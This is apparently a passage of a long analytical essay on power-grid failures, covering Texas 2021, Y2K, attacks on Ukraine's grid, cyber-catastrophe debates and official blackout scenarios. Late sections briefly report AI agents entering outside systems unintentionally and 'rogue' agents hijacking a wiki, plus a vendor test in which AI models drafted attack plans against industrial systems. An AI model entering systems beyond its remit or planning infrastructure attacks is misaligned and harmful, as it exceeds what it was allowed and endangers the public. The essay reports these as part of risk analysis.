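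He also compares individual blackouts. Hurricane Ida cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana in 2021, many of them for over a week in extreme heat and during the COVID-19 pandemic, without causing unrest. An insurance database covering American catastrophes since 1949 contains no case of unrest after a natural disaster, although it would miss incidents that cost insurers little. Very long blackouts are too rare to support firm conclusions. One study he cites found only 34 major blackouts of more than 100 hours worldwide between 1965 and 2015.

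Johansmeyer knows of no blackout since 1977 that led to rioting comparable to New York's that year. Venezuela's national blackout of March 2019 is a strong counterexample. Crowds in Maracaibo, the country's second-largest city, looted hundreds of shops over several days. As in New York in 1977, many residents were already poor and angry with the authorities. They also had little cash, and card payments had stopped working, so many could not have bought food even from an open shop.

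### Months of shortage

New York, Louisiana and Spain all had food nearby and help on the way. Sieges and famines are a more severe test of how people behave, though war and dictatorship make them hard to compare with a peacetime failure.

In the winter of 1944–45, cities in the German-occupied western Netherlands had almost no gas, coal or electricity, and official rations fell below 1,000 calories a day. About 20,000 people died. Communal kitchens and church groups continued to feed people, and many city residents walked or cycled to farms to trade their belongings for food. Those with nothing to trade did worst. People also tore wood out of empty houses to burn. Dutch society became poorer and more dishonest, but violence did not become widespread.

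Leningrad suffered far more. Hundreds of thousands of civilians starved during the German siege, most of them in the first winter. Neighbours and work groups kept some people alive, while others stole bread and ration cards, and police arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism. The city government kept rationing going throughout, but it had a powerful secret police, so continued public order is weak evidence that people cooperated by choice.

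In 1980 the anthropologist Robert Dirks compared accounts of many famines and described a common sequence. At first people share more widely than usual, although some riot. As hunger continues they share only with close relatives, and in the last stage even households break up. Disaster researchers who arrive in the first days would mainly see the beginning of this sequence.

People would therefore probably keep cooperating through a blackout of several weeks if food kept arriving. Over months of hunger, they would increasingly limit their help to their own families, and public order would depend increasingly on whether some authority could still collect food and ration it fairly. Even the Dutch and Leningrad cases do not show what would happen without outside help, because trucks brought food to Leningrad across a frozen lake and Allied aircraft dropped it over the Netherlands in the last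 days of the war.

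## Texas, February 2021: whether engineering and incentives contain failures

Engineers and regulators try to keep failures from growing into large blackouts, but in February 2021 their defences nearly failed in Texas. During a week of extreme cold, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, deliberately cut off power to millions of people to prevent a total collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The most detailed account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the reliability organization NERC.

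### Why frequency falls

The large generators on an alternating-current grid spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency, which in North America should be 60 hertz (Hz). When customers use more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes out of the energy of motion stored in the spinning machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls with them. At first, the rate of change is

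df/dt = f × (P − L) / 2E

where f is the frequency, P the power supplied, L the demand and E the stored energy. In Texas on the night of the near miss, E ranged from 254 to 349 gigawatt-seconds. With E at 300, a sudden shortage of 1,000 MW would lower the frequency by 0.1 Hz every second, so it would reach 59.4 Hz in six seconds if nothing else changed.

When a power plant fails, others with spare capacity usually open their valves within seconds, some industrial customers disconnect automatically by prior agreement, and many motors draw less power as they slow down. The frequency keeps falling only when plants fail faster than these responses can make up for the loss.

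Running too slowly can damage a turbine through vibration and heat, so protective relays disconnect power stations when the frequency stays low. The Texas rules allowed disconnection after nine minutes at or below 59.4 Hz, and much sooner at lower frequencies. Automatic load-shedding relays were set to disconnect at least 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, 15% at 58.9 Hz and 25% at 58.5 Hz.

The two sets of relays were poorly coordinated. Between 59.4 and 59.3 Hz, the nine-minute timers at the power stations were running, but automatic load shedding had not yet begun. Only control-room operators could act in that range.

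### Four minutes and 23 seconds

Demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on 14 February. From about 10 p.m., the grid lost roughly 6,000 MW of generation in three hours, more than half of it because equipment froze. ERCOT, the grid operator, first called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency, and then ordered local grid companies to start cutting power to some customers.

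| Time on 15 February | Frequency | Total load shedding ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 a.m. | Falls below 59.4 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:54 a.m. | 59.304 Hz, the lowest point | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz, then back above 59.4 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Still rising | 10,500 MW |
| 2:02 a.m. | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW |

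The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, generators would have begun disconnecting. About 17,000 MW of generation was at risk, or 28% of what was running. Automatic load shedding at its required maximum would have removed only about 15,400 MW of demand, so it might not have offset the loss. A total blackout was therefore a real possibility, though FERC and NERC do not treat it as certain.

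Load shedding saved the grid by reducing demand below what the remaining turbines could supply, which let them speed up again. The frequency kept rising even though seven more generators failed or cut their output between 1:57 and 2:01 a.m.

The frequency fell to within 0.004 Hz of the point at which automatic load shedding should begin. A slightly deeper fall might have helped by triggering an immediate cut of another 5% of demand. But operators had already disconnected customers by hand, so a sudden extra cut could also have pushed voltage too high in places. Excessive voltage brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids in 2025.

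Some plants failed before the nine-minute limit. Low or rapidly changing frequency caused 13 outages totalling 3,959 MW. In one case, a 933 MW coal unit shut down during the recovery. As frequency rose quickly, its turbine valves began to close while its boiler was still producing steam, and the pressure became too high.

### How power and gas failed each other

The grid was stable by 2:30 a.m. but remained short of power for three days. Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW that evening, the largest deliberate power cut in American history.

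A shortage of natural gas was a large part of the problem. Gas comes out of the ground with water, which can freeze and block a well. Some producers also closed wells in advance to protect them. By 17 February, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had fallen by more than half from its January average, and many power stations could not get enough fuel.

Load shedding then made the gas shortage worse. Grid companies keep lists of customers they should not cut off, such as hospitals, but most of the gas production and processing facilities in the inquiry's survey were not on them. Some of these facilities lost electricity and produced less gas, which left power stations with less fuel. Nobody knows how much of the decline in gas this loop caused, because the cold was closing wells and bringing down power lines at the same time. Faster automation, including AI in grid control, would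 not have prevented this loop if it had used the same lists.

ERCOT had intended the outages to rotate, but the local companies had to spare critical customers and keep at least a quarter of demand available for automatic load shedding. With 20,000 MW to cut, they had too few other circuits to rotate the outages. Broken pipes and power outages also lowered water pressure, and authorities told more than 14 million people in cities including Houston, San Antonio and Austin to boil their water.

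Texas could import at most 1,220 MW because its grid is almost separate from neighbouring grids. Two neighbouring grid operators imported nearly 13,000 MW from regions farther east, and their load shedding for lack of power lasted only a few hours. Stronger links would probably have helped Texas, but they would also have left less power for those neighbours. The separation did prevent the fall in frequency from spreading beyond the Texas grid.

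### The units needed for a restart

If the grid had collapsed, ERCOT would have needed a black start. It had 28 units under contract for this, located at 13 power plants according to the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*. At 1:45 a.m., shortly before the grid's frequency reached its lowest point, four of the units were unavailable and two could produce only part of their normal output, which removed 14% of the black-start capacity. The inquiry also gives a figure of 82%, which counts every unit that had trouble at any time during the storm, though they were not all out at once.

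A restart would therefore probably have been possible, but slow. All 28 units used natural gas as their main fuel, and the gas system was failing too, although some units could also burn oil. Texas could not have counted on neighbouring grids for the power to begin the restart, as Spain later did. Heins writes in *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* that a total blackout could have lasted weeks. This is a judgment, since Texas has never restarted its grid after a total blackout.

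A follow-up study, FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), found that ERCOT had used simulations to check that it had enough black-start units, but still relied heavily on gas. The study recommended a joint restart plan for the gas and electricity industries, gas stored away from the plants, and tests in which dual-fuel units start on their backup fuel alone. These recommendations were voluntary. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) later examined the rest of the country.

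### How many people died

The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that the state's final count was 246 deaths across 77 counties, including people who died of their injuries as late as June. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February alone, with a range of 426 to 978. As in Puerto Rico, the official count probably missed many indirect deaths.

Two comparisons suggest that the loss of services killed people who would have survived the cold alone, although the cold could have caused many of these deaths without a blackout. Neighbouring states that the storm hit hard, but that had no widespread outages, showed no similar spike in deaths, according to KUT (2021). In Texas, 231 of 1,174 nursing homes reported losing power or water. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that mortality in these homes was 0.13 percentage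 points higher than it would otherwise have been (interval 0.03 to 0.23).

### The case that failures stay bounded

Engineers who expect failures to stay bounded rely on several defences, each of which limits the damage when another fails. In Texas, as in Spain, relays would probably have protected most of the equipment even in a total blackout. ERCOT also kept at least 2,300 MW in reserve, enough to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear reactor and the next largest unit. That reserve was far too small for a storm that disabled plants everywhere, but it gave operators time to begin load shedding. Grid operators also practise restarting the grid after a total blackout, and ERCOT held such training in 2020.

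Companies also have a financial reason to prepare. During the emergency, the wholesale price of electricity in Texas reached its legal cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. A 300 MW plant that stood idle for 70 hours at that price lost the chance to earn $189 million. A company that causes harm may also face lawsuits, higher insurance premiums or new regulation.

Governments tend to impose new rules after a serious failure. In June 2021 Texas passed a law requiring power stations and the gas facilities that supply them to prepare for extreme weather and accept inspections. The law also required regulators to decide which gas facilities should keep their power during load shedding. A new federal standard approved that August requires generators to have cold-weather plans. The inquiry recommended further measures, including retrofits of existing plants and a corrective plan after every freeze-related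 outage, according to S&P Global (2021).

Texas has since come through several winter storms without ordering load shedding. In December 2022 it met demand of about 74,000 MW, more than the 2021 record, while utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas had to cut off customers. Demand was higher still in the cold spells of January 2024 and February 2025. This is good evidence that the grid improved, but it doesn't show that the grid could withstand another storm like the one in 2021, because the later storms were shorter or less severe in Texas. New solar farms and batteries also helped, so inspections and winter preparations explain only part of the improvement.

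### Advice that owners did not take

Texas had already been warned, which weakens this case. In February 2011, cold weather disabled power stations and forced ERCOT to shed load for more than seven hours. Federal investigators then recommended insulation, windbreaks, better maintenance of the electric cables that keep pipes warm, and designing new plants for the lowest temperatures recorded nearby. They also recommended reviewing which gas facilities needed protection from load shedding. Ten years later, the exposure of gas facilities to load shedding created the loop between gas and power.

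Owners largely failed to follow this advice, which was not mandatory. In 2021, 26 generating units in Texas had no winter plan at all. Across the wider region, 81% of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures within the units' stated limits. Declarations about winter preparations were a poor guide to readiness, since 147 of the 153 companies that the inquiry surveyed in Texas had filed them. The advice did have some effect. ERCOT inspected plants, and fewer instruments froze in the cold spells between 2011 and 2021. Even so, 2021 was the fourth time in a decade that cold had endangered the American grid (Utility Dive, 2021).

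Incentives help explain the inaction. An owner pays for winter equipment every year but benefits only in a rare storm, and insulation does not help a plant that has no gas. The owner also bears little of the harm that an outage causes others. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion, far more than power companies could have paid. Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, and one Texas electricity cooperative filed for it within weeks, after receiving a bill of about $2 billion. Courts have reduced liability further. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT was immune from lawsuits, and an appeals court found that generators had no duty to supply households during the storm.

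The same reasoning applies to any company whose failure could harm far more people than its customers. Private incentives can be strong enough to prevent ordinary outages but too weak to prevent the largest ones. Regulation can close this gap, but in Texas binding rules came only after people had died.

### Whether accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more fundamental objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are so complex that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If such a system is also tightly coupled, he argued, its design makes serious accidents unavoidable, even if they are rare. He called these accidents "normal". Perrow added that safety devices can make matters worse by introducing more complexity.

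The mismatch between the two sets of relays in Texas fits this description, as does the coal unit that shut down because the grid was recovering. But the main cause does not, because investigators had described it ten years earlier and owners could have reduced the danger with insulation and windbreaks. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled systems with fairly simple interactions between their parts. The Texas failure is stronger evidence about incentives than about unavoidable accidents.

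Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow by studying organizations that seemed to contradict his theory. In the 1980s they observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a large electric utility, which ran dangerous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Staff trained constantly, reported small errors and kept backups. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank.

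The performance of ERCOT's control room supports this reply. Its operators issued five orders in 40 minutes and raised the frequency in time, although the pandemic had forced ERCOT to cancel that winter's load-shedding drills. This high reliability did not extend to the owners of the power stations and gas wells that ERCOT depended on. They showed much less discipline, and nobody was in charge of all these organizations.

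The Berkeley studies also have a selection problem, because the researchers chose organizations with good records and, in most cases, generous budgets. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons. He expected the weapons command to strongly support high reliability theory, but he found a series of dangerous incidents and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. No accidental nuclear detonation had occurred, and that record alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

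### What a near miss is evidence of

The Texas near miss is evidence for both sides. Load shedding worked as intended and the grid never collapsed, but luck also played a part. A reactor of about 1,300 MW at the South Texas nuclear plant shut down that morning, less than four hours after the grid's frequency reached its lowest point. If it had shut down at 1:54 a.m., the frequency would almost certainly have fallen far enough to start automatic load shedding. Without a detailed simulation, FERC and NERC could not say what would have happened next.

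People often draw too much comfort from such near misses. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people tended to judge a manager whose project had narrowly escaped disaster much as they judged one whose project had simply succeeded. In estimating risk, a near miss should count as something between a success and a disaster. It is evidence that a grid's defences can hold, but also that grids come close to collapse more often than the record of total blackouts suggests.

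### The year 2000 fault

The year 2000 problem is the closest software counterpart to the Texas freeze, because it was also a common-mode failure that experts predicted. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. A program might then miscalculate a person's age, reject a valid card or stop. Because the shortcut was so common, some people feared that power, water and banking would all fail on the same night. Perrow added a postscript about it to the 1999 edition of his book.

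Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems. When the date came, essential services kept working almost everywhere. The failures that did occur were real but contained:

- In Britain, thousands of card terminals stopped accepting payments on 28 December 1999, because they checked dates four days ahead, and shops had to use paper slips or take cash.
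- A date error at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield led it to give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.
- The United States temporarily lost information from some of its spy satellites after a faulty repair to the computers on the ground.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most of the Y2K spending had been unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less to prepare than the United States or Britain, as had many small businesses and schools, yet few of them had serious problems. In his view, most organizations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Several governments had also provided an early test when they began their 2000 budget year in April or July 1999 with few problems.

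A US Senate committee judged the repairs more favorably in its final report of February 2000, subtitled *Crisis Averted*. It pointed out that countries that spent little often depended less on computers, and that those that started late could learn from others' work. They also used much of the same commercial software, so they received corrected versions suppliers had written for customers elsewhere. Comparing national budgets therefore understates what the repairs achieved.

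This explanation works better for Russia than for Italy, a rich country with modern banks and power stations. Shared software can explain why Italy's commercial programs worked, but not why so few of its custom-built systems failed badly. Most likely, repairs prevented much disruption to payrolls, billing and banking, and the threat of widespread power or water outages was overstated. Many power station controllers did not use the year for anything important, and staff could often restart or bypass those that did.

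The people who repaired the Year 2000 bug knew what the flaw was, which systems were likely to contain it, and when they had to finish. They also had several years to test their fixes. If a flaw in widely shared software is unknown until it causes failures, suppliers can still send every customer the same fix, but they first have to find the flaw while the affected services are down.

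## Ukraine since 2015: whether attack is worse than accident

Hackers attacked Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 and again in 2016, cutting power for a few hours before operators restored it by hand. The United States and its allies blame Russian military intelligence for both attacks. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have destroyed power stations and transformers, and Ukraine was still rationing electricity in December 2026.

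| Attack | Who lost power | For how long | Damage to power equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, December 2015 | About 230,000 people, mostly in western Ukraine | 1–6 hours | Little or none |
| Cyberattack, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv and its surroundings, about 200 MW | About an hour | Little or none |
| Attempted cyberattack, April 2022 | Nobody, though 2 million people were at risk | None | None |
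| Missile and drone strikes, November 2022 | 4.5 million people | Hours to days, followed by rationing | Heavy |
| Missile and drone strikes, autumn 2026 | People in most regions | Up to 16 hours a day in some regions | Heavy |

### Power restored by hand

Johansmeyer considers the 2015 attack the most damaging cyberattack on any power grid. Even if all 230,000 people had been separate customers and had lost power for the full six hours, the loss would have been about 1.4 million customer-hours, less than 1/4,000 of the estimate for Typhoon Haiyan.

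The three power companies involved sent staff to substations to close the switches by hand. The attack had ruined some of their control equipment, so they ran parts of their networks manually for months. They could do this because the lines and transformers still worked and the staff knew how to run them without computers.

The 2016 attack affected a single large substation and cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use that night. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably also tried to cause lasting physical damage, but failed. The April 2022 attempt could have been much larger. Johansmeyer reports that it included software meant to slow the restoration of power. He still doubts that a successful attack would have kept the power off for a week, because damage from cyberattacks is usually easier to reverse than damage from storms or bombs.

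### Power stations and transformers destroyed

The strikes of November 2022 shut down about 40% of Ukraine's grid, according to a German research institute that Johansmeyer cites. On 23 November all of the country's nuclear plants lost their connection to the grid at the same time, and operators needed about two days to reconnect them all.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) says that Ukraine had about 38 GW of dispatchable capacity before 2022, meaning power stations that can produce on demand, and lost 19 GW in the first year of the war. This loss includes plants in occupied territory, such as the huge Zaporizhzhia nuclear station, so strikes caused only part of it. After heavier attacks in spring 2024, only 12 GW remained, while winter demand can reach 18 GW.

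By October 2025 the energy ministry expected to have 17.6 GW available, but new strikes were already undoing some of the repairs. Russia had destroyed the Trypilska power station in spring 2024. Engineers rebuilt it, but 19 drones severely damaged it again in September 2025. In October, strikes stopped almost 60% of Ukraine's gas production, which supplies district heating and some of the most flexible power stations.

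According to *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026), Ukraine's energy system avoided collapse in the winter of 2025–26 but remained highly vulnerable. Attacks intensified again in autumn 2026, and the energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector between September and late November, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). On 3 November, strikes stopped three thermal power stations belonging to DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, according to NV's *Russia strikes three DTEK power plants, forcing all to halt electricity generation* (2026).

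By 25 November some regions were without power for up to 16 hours a day, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026). Vivdych's *Fix it, get hit again* (2026) reports that the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions for 4 December.

The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group expects electricity shortages until the end of March 2027 even if Russia carries out no major new strikes. It forecasts that unmet demand could reach 5.25 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 11–12% of what the country needs (Izvestia Ukraine, *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року*, 2026). In the April 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal would have lost only about 0.54 TWh even if no power had been restored for 17 hours. Ukraine, with a smaller population, could therefore lose about ten times as much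 electricity in one winter.

### What kept the grid working

Repair crews restored about 3 GW of generating capacity before the winter of 2024–25. They depend on spare parts, and a large transformer can take more than a year to build, so European countries have sent equipment from their own stocks and from retired plants. Lithuania dismantled a closed power station in Vilnius and shipped it to Ukraine.

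Ukraine also imports electricity. It connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, weeks after the invasion, and in 2024 it imported a record 4.4 TWh. Imports are most useful just after an attack. In October 2025 they were 2.5 times higher than in September, according to DiXi Group. But congested lines limited imports to about 2.1 GW in winter, and strikes increasingly cut off the east, where shortages are worst, from the well-supplied west.

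Rationing fills the remaining gap and saves power for essential facilities. Scheduled cuts at least let people plan. On 5 December, Укрінформ's *На Дніпропетровщині після масштабного знеструмлення повертають графіки відключень світла* (2026) reported that the Dnipropetrovsk region was returning to its rationing schedule after a large blackout, which was an improvement. But people in tall buildings can lose more than light. One woman told ABC News that her elderly mother's building in Kyiv loses heat, gas and water whenever the power fails.

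Small generators make the system harder to destroy. The IEA notes that wind turbines and small gas plants are more complicated and costly to attack than a large power station, and Ukrainian households and businesses keep adding solar panels and diesel generators. DTEK has also opened six battery sites that can together supply 600,000 homes for two hours. But these additions are still too small. Bondarenko (2026) reports in *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* that growth in renewable power will not get Ukraine through the winter and that a former head of the grid operator called the programme a virtual failure.

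### How an attacker differs from an accident

A technical fault usually leaves most equipment intact, as in Spain. A storm can destroy much more, but it passes and crews can start work. An attacker can choose equipment that is hard to replace, wait for cold weather and strike the same place again. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* that repeated strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. Ukraine's energy minister says Russia also targets the crews (Vivdych).

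An attacker can also make unlikely combinations of failures happen. A disaster that requires several safeguards to fail together is usually very unlikely to happen by chance. But Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Systemic Cyber Risk* that a patient opponent who looks for weak points can sometimes make those failures almost certain. Risk estimates based on past accidents may therefore be far too low for deliberate attacks.

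Defences designed for accidents still work against some attacks. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (September 2026) reported that sabotage at a substation near Cologne had knocked out five generating units totalling 4,200 MW. The wider electricity supply remained stable. Continental Europe keeps its fastest reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the grid did well, though the units may not all have stopped at the same moment. Reserves can cover a single act of sabotage much as they cover a fault, but they cannot replace power stations that an enemy destroys faster than crews can rebuild them.

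Attackers also have limits. Missiles are expensive, and air defences shoot many of them down. Ukraine has retaliated against Russian oil refineries and says it has disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity. Neither retaliation nor diplomacy has stopped Russia's campaign. President Zelensky said Russia attacked energy facilities 76 times in the week after President Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*.

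Russia has not bombed power stations or transformer factories in the countries that supply Ukraine with electricity and spare parts, presumably because most of those countries belong to NATO. Ukraine's recovery depends heavily on this restraint, and in a wider war its neighbours might need all their spare parts themselves.

Attack is clearly worse than accident when the attacker can destroy equipment and strike repeatedly. Cyberattacks on grids have so far done much less harm than storms. Even the bombing of Ukraine's grid has not been worse than every natural disaster, since Hurricane Maria left many Puerto Ricans continuously without power for months, which most of Ukraine has avoided.

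### Why a cyber catastrophe has not happened

People have warned of a catastrophic cyberattack since the 1990s. *Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk*, a study for the OECD (Sommer and Brown, 2011), asked whether a cyber event could be as damaging as a pandemic or the banking crisis of 2007–10. It concluded that very few single events could cause such a global shock. The possible exceptions it gave were a successful attack on one of the internet's basic protocols and a very large solar flare that destroyed satellites and other communications equipment.

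Sommer and Brown expected most other cyber events to be local and short. To sustain an attack, attackers have to study their targets closely, stay hidden and find new weaknesses as defenders close the old ones. The effects are also hard to predict, so an attack may achieve little or spread to the attacker's own allies. They thought a war fought only with cyberweapons unlikely, since no aggressor has a strategic reason to use only one type of weapon.

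They were more worried about combinations. Silicon UK's *Coordinated Cyber-Attack Could Create 'Perfect Storm'* quotes their warning about two cyber events happening together, or one happening during another disaster or attack. In a small example, the security firm Mandiant reported that hackers caused a power outage in Ukraine in October 2022, on the same day as a mass missile attack. The missiles did far more damage, so this case shows that combined attacks happen but not that the combination made matters much worse.

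James Lewis gave other reasons for doubt in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a 2020 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. He argued that mass destruction required planning and skills that most attackers lacked. Russia and China had the skills but mainly wanted to spy on the United States and put political pressure on it, and a catastrophic attack would invite an equally catastrophic response. Criminals had little to gain from such an attack. Like Lawson, Lewis drew on the bombing campaigns of the Second World War.

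Two of his supporting claims need correcting. He writes that nobody died in the 2003 blackout, but there were excess deaths in New York. He also writes that no one has ever died from a cyberattack. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 ransomware attack had caused a long delay in a patient's blood test result, and that the delay had contributed to the patient's unexpected death during the attack.

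The sceptics also disagree about deterrence. Sommer and Brown argue that it does not work against cyberattacks because victims often cannot tell whom to punish. Lewis argues that attackers hold back because they cannot be sure of staying anonymous. His view fits the behaviour of major powers at peace with each other, but it offers little reassurance to a country at war. Russia did not need to hide its cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid once it was openly bombing the grid.

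Johansmeyer finds that major cyber events have caused total losses of about $326 billion since 1998. He counts only events that affected many people and cost at least $800 million, adjusted for inflation. None cost more than $40 billion. The Texas outages of 2021 alone probably cost about a quarter as much as all these cyber events combined, or more. He uses the comparison to criticize insurers' scenarios of cyber blackouts that cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

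He also reviewed 873 cyber operations from 2005 to 2023 in a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations. Most were espionage, and only eight involved sabotage or the destruction of data at energy facilities. The database leaves out operations that never became public, so it can't be used to estimate how often an attempt to black out a city would succeed.

These records are good evidence that a typical cyberattack will not cause a catastrophe, but weaker evidence about the worst possible attack, because a few decades is a short time in which to observe one. Forscey and colleagues accept that the damage has been contained so far, but argue that several incidents could have been much worse if the attackers had wanted more damage or if safeguards had failed. They add that attackers' motives can change quickly.

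### Whether AI weakens the sceptics' case

In October 2026 the security firm Frenos published a test of how well AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The researchers gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to work out how to reach particular objectives. The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts.

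The other models did much worse. Three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. Some low scores may reflect refusals to help rather than a lack of skill.

Carrying out an attack is harder than planning one, because a real attacker would have to get into a working network, cope with equipment that differs from its description, and avoid defenders. Keeping the power off would be harder still if staff could restore it by hand, as they did in Ukraine. Frenos also sells security for industrial systems, so it benefits when customers are alarmed. It did not name the models it tested, which makes its results hard to check. But its researchers used a fairly simple setup, and better tools might have raised the scores.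 AI agents have also entered real outside systems in 2026 without anyone intending it, so the gap between planning and acting may be narrowing.

AI most weakens the argument that attackers lack the skill. Lewis complained in 2020 that forecasters kept predicting that criminals and terrorists would acquire advanced capabilities within two or three years. Such forecasts are now harder to dismiss. Sommer and Brown considered the need for sustained work a major obstacle, but a model can analyze a target for weeks without a break, which makes that work easier.

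The argument from restraint is more convincing for governments, which would still face retaliation, than for small groups with no territory or economy to lose. These groups would also gain the most from easier access to expertise. They would still find it hard to predict or control the effects of an attack, but a group that wanted only disruption might not care.

Sabin reports that the White House, AI companies and security organizations have started programmes to give infrastructure operators resources and lower their costs. One is a foundation for American utilities set up by Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organization. But many operators are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt service. Johansmeyer finds that more than 90% of the losses from major cyber events came between 1998 and 2008, and he credits better security for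 the decline since then. If AI helps attackers faster than operators can improve their defences, the low losses since 2008 will be a poor guide to the future.

Whether the damage can be reversed depends more on the equipment and the people who run it than on the attacker's skill. Better planning alone does not destroy a transformer, and field crews can close a switch no matter how sophisticated the software that opened it. But if utilities hand more control to AI and stop training people to work without it, an attack no more skilled than the one in 2015 could cut power for much longer than six hours.

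## Worst cases in government plans and grid exercises

Governments plan for blackouts larger than any their countries have had. British officials plan around a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of a risk once they exclude highly unlikely variants. They use it to decide what to prepare for, but a blackout could be worse. The four official scenarios below differ most in how long the emergency lasts.

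| | Britain, National Risk Register | Germany, study for parliament (2011) | US advisory council (2018) | GridEx VIII, North America (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extreme weather, cyberattack or cascading technical faults | Technical or human error, crime, terrorism, epidemic or extreme weather | An event with little or no warning, possibly including a cyber and physical attack | Coordinated attack by a hostile state |
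| Area | All of Great Britain, in winter | Several federal states | Several states or regions, tens of millions of people | United States and Canada |
| Duration | Up to 7 days, but months for some services if damage is severe | At least 2 weeks | Weeks to months | Two days of play and a one-day discussion |
| Deaths or cost | Some deaths, no figure | Illness or death for "very large numbers", no figure | No figure | Not an estimate |
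| Likelihood | Low | Not quantified | Not quantified | Not a forecast |
| Early failures | Mains power everywhere, then phones, water, sewage, fuel and gas | Landlines, electric trains, road junctions and petrol stations | Mutual aid between utilities | Communication between organizations, and legal means to stop drones |

The British scenario comes from the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*. In it, everyone without a generator loses power at the same moment. Engineers reconnect small groups of customers within hours and build a "skeletal network" over a few days. Rural areas would probably recover before cities, whose networks are more complex, and the north might recover before the south because of where the power stations are. Another entry in the register, *Cyber attack*, covers the same total loss caused deliberately.

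Great Britain has never had a total shutdown, according to its grid operator, NESO, so the seven-day figure is a planning judgment. Under the official target, by the end of 2026 NESO must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

In 2018, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials that advises the US president, considered a longer outage. It defined a catastrophic outage as one beyond modern experience that exhausts mutual aid between utilities, and concluded that such an outage would overwhelm existing national plans and resources. It recommended that households prepare to manage for 14 days, and that towns set up "community enclaves", where essential services located close together would keep running for the surrounding population.

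North American utilities rehearse their response every two years in GridEx, an exercise run by the reliability organization NERC. More than 370 organizations took part in the latest exercise, in November 2025, and participation was 48% higher than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). Utility Dive reported that in one scenario, drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) also mentions a sporting event and military threats.

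The exercise exposed a legal problem for utilities, which can watch a drone approach but usually cannot stop it until it has landed, because American regulators treat drones like any other aircraft. A NERC vice president told Utility Dive that by then it was "often too late".

Communication was another weakness. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists a recommendation that the regional grid coordinators and the industry's main council for dealing with government communicate better with each other during a large emergency. The 2023 exercise had led to similar advice about backup voice and data links, according to Daily Energy Insider. Exercises like this can reveal a missing contact or an unclear law, but GridEx cannot show how long a real blackout would last, because the organizers choose the attack and no equipment breaks.

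### Two weeks without power in Germany

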